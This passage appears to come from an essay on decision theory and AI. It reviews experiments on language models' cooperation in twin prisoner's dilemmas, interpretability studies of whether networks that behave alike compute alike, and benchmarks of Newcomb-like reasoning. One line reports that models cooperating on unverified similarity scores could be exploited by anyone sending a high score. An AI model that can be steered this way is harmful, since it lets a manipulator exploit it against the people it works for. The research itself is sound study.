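Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested the similarity signal instead. They told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, in a single prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven out of ten answers, and never at 100%.

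Many of the models' written explanations treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. The models then had to decide what the other player would do if it didn't match. A few assumed it would do the opposite. At a score of 90%, cooperating is then worth $900,000 and defecting $101,000, the same as with the alien. More often, the models assumed that a player that didn't match would defect. Defecting is then worth only $1,000, so cooperating is better at any score above 0.1%.

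Kundu and colleagues turn this second idea into a definition of equilibrium. Let b be the probability that, if one player departs from their shared strategy, the other departs in the same way. If b is 0, this is ordinary game theory. If b is 1, exact copies must choose whatever is best for both. In the twin dilemma, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains $1,000 but loses $1,000,000 with probability b, so cooperation is stable when b is at least 0.001.

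The models' cooperation is not good evidence that they had detected such a link. Kundu and colleagues found that it hardly mattered which tests the score came from, and that the Gemini and Claude models they tested responded even to random scores. Three of the nine models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Anyone who could send these models a high score could exploit them.

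For copies of one language model, the rate at which their choices match is a poor guide to whether they should cooperate, because language models usually choose partly at random. Two copies with the same prompt have the same probability p of cooperating, but each makes its own random draw. If p is 0.5, their choices match only half the time, which is below the threshold of 0.5005. Each copy then earns $500,500 on average, but would earn $1,000,000 if p were 1 for both.

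Training can also teach copies to ignore what they share. In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reported an experiment with Kimi K2.6. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and graded each by its average score against the other 15. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got 0. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. When 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect, each cooperator averages about 0.47 and each defector 1.6, and the group average is 0.75. Training reinforces answers that score above the group average, so it favours defection even though the group would score highest if every answer cooperated. The grading holds the other answers fixed, as a CDT agent does. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory.

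### Whether the link is dependence

In all these games, programs can cooperate without having the same code or giving the same output on every input. Their outputs need to be linked in the game they are playing, and each program needs some way of knowing about that link.

Programs that read each other's code depend on each other in FDT's sense, even if they don't share a decision function. FairBot's choice depends on what PrudentBot's program returns, much as the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent. Barasz and colleagues make this comparison themselves. Two systems can therefore depend on each other because they compute the same function, or because one predicts or copies the other's output.

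This doesn't favor FDT over CDT. A CDT agent choosing which program to submit against a FairBot could also submit a FairBot, because its choice of program causes the other program to cooperate. The theories differ when the agent chooses after the other player has read its code. A CDT agent will then defect, since nothing it does can change what the other player saw. A FairBot that could prove in advance that the agent will defect would defect too.

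An agent can prove that another player's choice will match its own even when that choice doesn't depend on its own. For example, it can prove "if I cooperate, so will the other" about CooperateBot, because CooperateBot always cooperates. PrudentBot avoids cooperating with CooperateBot by checking how its opponent treats DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues show that if a program decides only by proving things about how its opponent treats *it*, it can't cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. So an agent may need to know what the other player would do with a different partner, even though it only cares about this game.

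The alien offers neither code nor a signal that would change if the agent chose differently. An FDT agent should therefore estimate the probability that the alien's choice really depends on the agent's, which is close to what Kundu and colleagues call b, rather than treat the 0.9 as r. At the twin dilemma's payoffs, even a 1% probability makes cooperating better by $9,000.

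## What is known about networks that behave alike

The alien, the two lookup tables and the four networks that play Newcomb's problem are hypothetical, but experiments can show whether real networks that behave alike also compute alike. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) first studied two small networks that they had designed to match, then networks that had learned a task through training.

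### Two ways to copy a bit

The designed networks consist of units that are either on or off and sometimes make random errors. The experimenter switches an input unit on or off and reads an output unit two steps later.

The first network is a chain in which one unit copies the input and a second unit copies the first, each with a 69.7% chance of copying correctly. The output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.697² + 0.303², or about 0.578.

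The second network is recurrent, meaning that its units feed back into one another. It has four units, and at each step a unit should come on if an odd number of the other three were on. Unit 1 serves as both input and output. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 each combine the input with the starting states of two other units. When unit 1 combines those three results at the next step, every other starting state enters twice and cancels out, so only the input is left. The units follow their rule 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time, and the output matches the input if they make an even number of mistakes. The probability of that is

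(1 + 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70) / 2 ≈ 0.578,

where each factor is twice a unit's reliability minus one.

Someone who only sets the input and reads the output after two steps can't tell these networks apart, however many trials they run. If they also read one unit halfway through, about 17 trials will give them odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. If they read all four units, they need about four trials to reach the same odds.

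He and colleagues prove that for every recurrent network of this kind, there is a network without feedback that behaves the same way at a chosen delay. The two networks' outputs may still differ at earlier or later times, so whether they behave alike depends on what counts as the output, as it did for timing and heat.

Recording only some of a network's units may not be enough to identify its computation. In similar networks with two hidden units, recordings of the other units depend only on the product of the hidden units' factors in the formula above. Factors of 0.4 and 0.8 would produce the same recordings as factors of 0.5 and 0.64. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to set one of the hidden units directly.

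### Thirty networks that learned parity

Researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read six binary digits and report after each one whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Every network got all 64 possible sequences right, so all 30 compute the same function on these sequences.

To find out where a network stored the parity, the researchers had it read three digits from one sequence and, in a separate run, three from a "donor" sequence. They copied the values of some hidden units from the donor run into the first run, then let the network read three more digits. If its answer was correct for the donor's three digits followed by the last three, the copied units had carried the parity. A network's circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set for which this works more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two units,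 nineteen had three units, and one had four units.

Trained networks can give the same output for every input in their domain and still differ internally. The experiment doesn't show whether their outputs would also match on a sequence of seven digits.

The researchers ran a similar test on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and on five models with the same architecture that differ only in their random training seed. The models had to complete sentences that mention two people and then name one of them again, as in "Anna and Tom sat down to eat, and Tom passed the bread to", where the right answer is "Anna". All six were right between 98.9% and 99.8% of the time, so they behave similarly but not identically. The components tested here were attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and each model has 144. When the test has to work 90% of the time, GPT-2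 small needs three heads to carry the answer and each of the other five needs two. When it has to work 95% of the time, some of those five need two heads and others need three.

Networks with circuits of different sizes can run the same algorithm. Suppose two networks track parity with one bit, which they flip whenever they read a 1. One stores the bit in a single unit, and the other stores it in three units and uses the majority value. To change the answer, an experimenter has to alter one unit in the first network and two in the second, but most people would say that both run the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite evidence of this in language models. Earlier work on the same sentence task found that larger models' circuits have more components even when the best account of what they do stays the same.

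Networks with the same circuit size can also use different algorithms. A third network could store a running count of the 1s in a single unit and check whether the count is odd. It would have the same circuit size as the network that stores one bit in one unit, but it would count the 1s instead of flipping a bit. If it couldn't count past six, it would give a wrong answer after seven 1s.

Circuit size also depends on the threshold. During one parity network's training, the best set of three units rose from just below the 90% threshold to just above it, so the circuit size fell from four to three. The network answered all 64 sequences correctly before and after the change. Circuit size is therefore better evidence about how a network stores an answer, and which parts someone would have to alter to change that answer, than about the method the network uses.

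### What 220 certified claims mean

He and colleagues also worked out how many trials it takes to establish a claim about the inside of a network. Take the network as it really is, and find the most similar network for which the claim would be false. The information distance between them, D, is the average amount of evidence that one trial gives for telling them apart, if the experimenter chooses the trials as well as possible. Let α be the acceptable risk of certifying a false claim. A method that is sure to certify the true claim eventually then needs, on average, at least

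ln(1/α) / D trials.

With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. D is zero for the two copying networks when the experimenter sees only the input and the output after two steps.

Suppose the claim is that some pair of heads carries the answer more than 90% of the time, and that the only pair that does so succeeds 92% of the time. Then D is

0.92 × ln(0.92/0.90) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.10) ≈ 0.0024,

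so the claim takes at least 1,260 trials or so. If the pair succeeds only 91% of the time, the figure is about 5,230. Halving the distance to the threshold makes the claim about four times as expensive to establish.

The researchers then tested seven newer language models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks: completing the sentences about names, recalling capital cities, and answering multiple-choice questions. They registered their claims in advance, each giving an upper limit on how many heads were needed to carry the answer at a given success rate. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Every certified set of heads also passed a check on new prompts.

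For each certified claim, the researchers found a small set of heads that carries the answer to one task, using a method with at most a 5% chance of certifying the claim if it were false. The certificate doesn't show how those heads work out the answer, or whether another model's heads do it the same way, so these results don't explain 220 pieces of a language model. The three remaining claims may also be true, since failing to certify a claim doesn't refute it.

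Showing that no smaller set would work is much harder. One successful pair proves that two heads are enough, but to prove that two are not enough, the researchers had to rule out every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model. When they had both results, they knew the exact size of the smallest set. Three models from one family recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, while the smaller and larger models needed exactly three.

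### Clocks and pizzas

Arithmetic on a clock face has become a standard test of whether networks that learn the same task learn the same algorithm. The network adds two numbers, starting again from zero when it reaches a limit, so on an ordinary clock 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do this with 59 numbers and concluded that the networks had learned at least two different algorithms.

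Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. The direction from the centre to this point is 15°, and doubling that gives 30°. For 6 + 7, which also comes to 1, the halfway point is in the opposite direction, at 195°, which also doubles to 30°. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

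The Pizza algorithm has trouble with two numbers that are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, because the point halfway between them is the centre, which has no direction. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order around each one. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

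Both algorithms end by giving every possible answer c a score and choosing the highest. If a and b are the numbers to be added and w is the angle between one number and the next, the scores on one circle are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor doesn't depend on c, so unless it is zero, both formulas favour the same answer. The two algorithms compute the same function if only the final answer counts as output, but different functions if the scores count too. Zhong and colleagues used the scores to tell the networks apart. On a scale where 0 means the right answer's score depends entirely on the distance between a and b, a network with ordinary attention got 0.85 and one with attention fixed at a constant got 0.17. They took the first to be a Clock and the second a Pizza.

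Two papers from 2025 dispute this conclusion in different ways. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10, because that is the only number below 91 in both the list 3, 10, 17 and so on and the list 10, 23, 36 and so on. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each group of neurons responds to answers that are close together on one circle, and the right answer is the one that fits all the circles. The number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions on the clock.

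McCracken and colleagues describe an abstract algorithm as a template that leaves some details open. For example, two programs can search a map in the same order even if they store the list of places to visit differently. On this view, Zhong and colleagues were right that Clock and Pizza are different circuits, but the circuits differ in details that the template leaves open.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and deny that the networks have different circuits. They downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the layer where the two algorithms should differ. For each circle, both the "Clock" and the "Pizza" network arranged the sums in a flat disc, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. Tests on hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result for both designs.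 The researchers conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

They did find a real difference in another design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding their representations. Its first layer keeps each number's position on the circle separately, so the sums form the surface of a doughnut instead of a disc. Adding the two positions turns the doughnut into the disc, so the researchers treat the disc as a simplified version of the doughnut. They argue that all the designs share one overall route from inputs to answer. Someone who cares about what the first layer keeps could still count two algorithms, because the disc loses some of the information about the two numbers that the doughnut preserves.

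Descriptions of what a network computes can also be too coarse. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues treated the layer that doubles the angle as a black box. They checked it by listing its output for every possible input, which would not have distinguished a calculation from a lookup table. The later paper looks inside the layer and finds that it does a form of numerical integration.

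The number of algorithms in these networks therefore depends on how much detail one includes, much as it did for the versions of Euclid's algorithm that Blass and colleagues discuss. But the papers also disagree about facts, such as whether a "Clock" network forms a disc. The answer to that question doesn't depend on the level of description, and researchers needed new measurements to find it.

### Matching networks without explaining them

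Researchers could avoid some of these disputes if they could tell whether two networks work the same way without first describing how they work. Sun and Toneva propose a method for this. They count two explanations of a network as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

To compare two networks in practice, researchers make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. They then measure how closely the internal activity of different networks matches, allowing for stretching, rotation and other linear changes. If a variant of each network is no closer to its original than to the other network, the two networks probably work alike. Repeating the comparison many times gives a score between 0 and 1.

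Sun and Toneva tried this on networks they had written by hand, so they knew how each one worked. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Of the six methods they used, four sorted the list first and two looked for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks that used the same method had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. So unlike a yes-or-no definition of sameness, the score can reflect partial resemblance.

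Sun and Toneva then compared models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the sentences about names. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters matched one with 160 million, which suggests that researchers could study the small model to learn how the large one does this task. Two of the Pythia models also resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

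The method still requires choosing how much detail to include. Sun and Toneva define an explanation relative to a level of abstraction because they found that a definition without one gives absurd results. The score also applies only to the task tested, so two models that complete sentences about names in the same way might still differ in how they decide whether to cooperate.

### Networks that may have no short algorithm

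These comparisons assume that each network has some simpler procedure to find. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, gives a reason to doubt that every network does. He describes an algorithm as a diagram of named operations. A program implements the algorithm if one can build it by replacing each operation in the diagram with a smaller program.

By this definition, one program implements many algorithms. Any program for the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm also implements the division version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. But a program that finds remainders another way implements only the division version. Two networks could likewise share one algorithm and differ in another, so it would be a mistake to ask whether they run the same algorithm as if each ran only one.

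Seiller calls an algorithm succinct if it is much smaller than the program that implements it, and argues that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm approaches zero as programs get longer. This follows because long programs far outnumber short descriptions. For example, there are 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2^101 descriptions of at most 100 bits. If a fixed procedure turns each description into one program, fewer than one in 2^899 of those programs has such a description.

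The procedure has to be fixed, because otherwise the one-step algorithm "run this program" would be a short description of every program. The result is also about programs in general, and training doesn't pick networks at random. The Pizza formula fits on one line and describes a network with thousands of parameters quite well. Seiller concludes only that we shouldn't expect *generic* settings of a network's parameters to have a succinct algorithm.

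If a large network's decision process had no short description, the process view would be hard to apply to it. Any complete description would be nearly as long as the network itself, and a second network trained from another seed would almost certainly not fit that description. The choices view would be unaffected, because the two networks could still choose alike.

### Newcomb-like questions for language models

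In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions to test how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, the current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, of which 407 have correct answers. Those 407 test whether a model understands the problems, for example by asking what a particular theory recommends. The other 130 are about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would recommend one-boxing.

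Models now understand the problems very well. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 questions right, where guessing would get 40%. This score is little evidence of which theory the model follows, because a model that can work out what several theories recommend could act on any of them.

The attitude questions are more relevant. Kundu and colleagues note that Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models favour EDT more, and that Anthropic found the same when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. But EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of these questions, so a model that always chose EDT's answer might be following either theory.

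Suppose two models gave the same answers to all 130 attitude questions, and the questions had been drawn at random from a much larger collection. If the models disagreed on 2.3% of the collection, they would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 130, so the test would be good evidence against frequent disagreement but not against rare disagreement. The questions were actually written by hand, so there is no particular collection that the result extends to.

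Randomness in models' answers makes it harder to tell whether two models behave alike. Kundu and colleagues collected ten answers for each decision. A model that cooperates only 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of cooperating in all ten, so two models that both did so could still have quite different rates of cooperation.

More questions would reduce these errors but could never establish that two models agree on *every* decision problem. For any finite test, two models could give the same answers and still disagree about a problem outside it. The parity networks were easy to test completely because they had only 64 possible inputs, but nobody can list every decision problem that someone could describe in English.

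A model can also give different answers to the same problem when it is described differently. In experiments by Kundu and colleagues, some models cooperated much less often when the prompt gave a score for how *different* the players were instead of how similar. The two scores can carry the same information, and the equations of CDT, EDT and FDT don't depend on which one the agent receives. A model that switches for this reason either misapplies its theory or follows none of the three consistently.

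### From answers to computation

The reasoning that models write before they answer might reveal more than the answers. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check this text for 17 kinds of justification. All the models often cited their own gain and rarely the total for both players. As the similarity score rose, more of them argued that similar reasoners would reach the same choice, in up to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 mini, which defected at every score, tended to treat the other player as a separate agent whose choice it couldn't affect, as a CDT agent would.

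This suggests that the models differ in how they reach their choices as well as in what they choose. However, written reasoning is also an output, and it needn't describe the computation that produced the choice. A table that stored Fiona's explanation beside her answer would output good reasons without using them to choose. Models may also be poor judges of each other's reasoning. When Kundu and colleagues asked models to rate how similar another model's reasoning was to their own, the models consistently gave high ratings. An agent that relied on such ratings to recognise its twins would probably mistake some other agents for twins.

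Neither DTBench nor these experiments examine what happens inside a model while it chooses. The copying test that He and colleagues used on parity could be used for this. An experimenter could give a model two versions of Newcomb's problem, one in which the predictor makes her prediction by simulating the model and one in which she makes it by tossing a coin. If the model takes one box in the first version and two in the second, the experimenter could copy the output of a few attention heads from the first run into the second. If the model then took one box in the second version, that would suggest that those heads carry information about whether the prediction tracks the choice.

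That alone wouldn't separate EDT from FDT, because both theories use this information in Newcomb's problem. The experimenter would also need a version where a lesion affects both the choice and the contents of the box, and nobody predicts the choice. Standard EDT recommends taking one box in that version, while FDT recommends taking both. If copying the same heads from the lesion run also made the model one-box, the heads would seem to carry evidence about the box's contents in general, as EDT requires. If only copying from the simulation run made the model one-box, that would fit FDT better.

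The same technique could distinguish two networks that always make the same choices. The summing and ratio networks responded differently when an accident halved one internal signal in each. Copying a signal from another run into each network could also make them respond differently, without damaging either.
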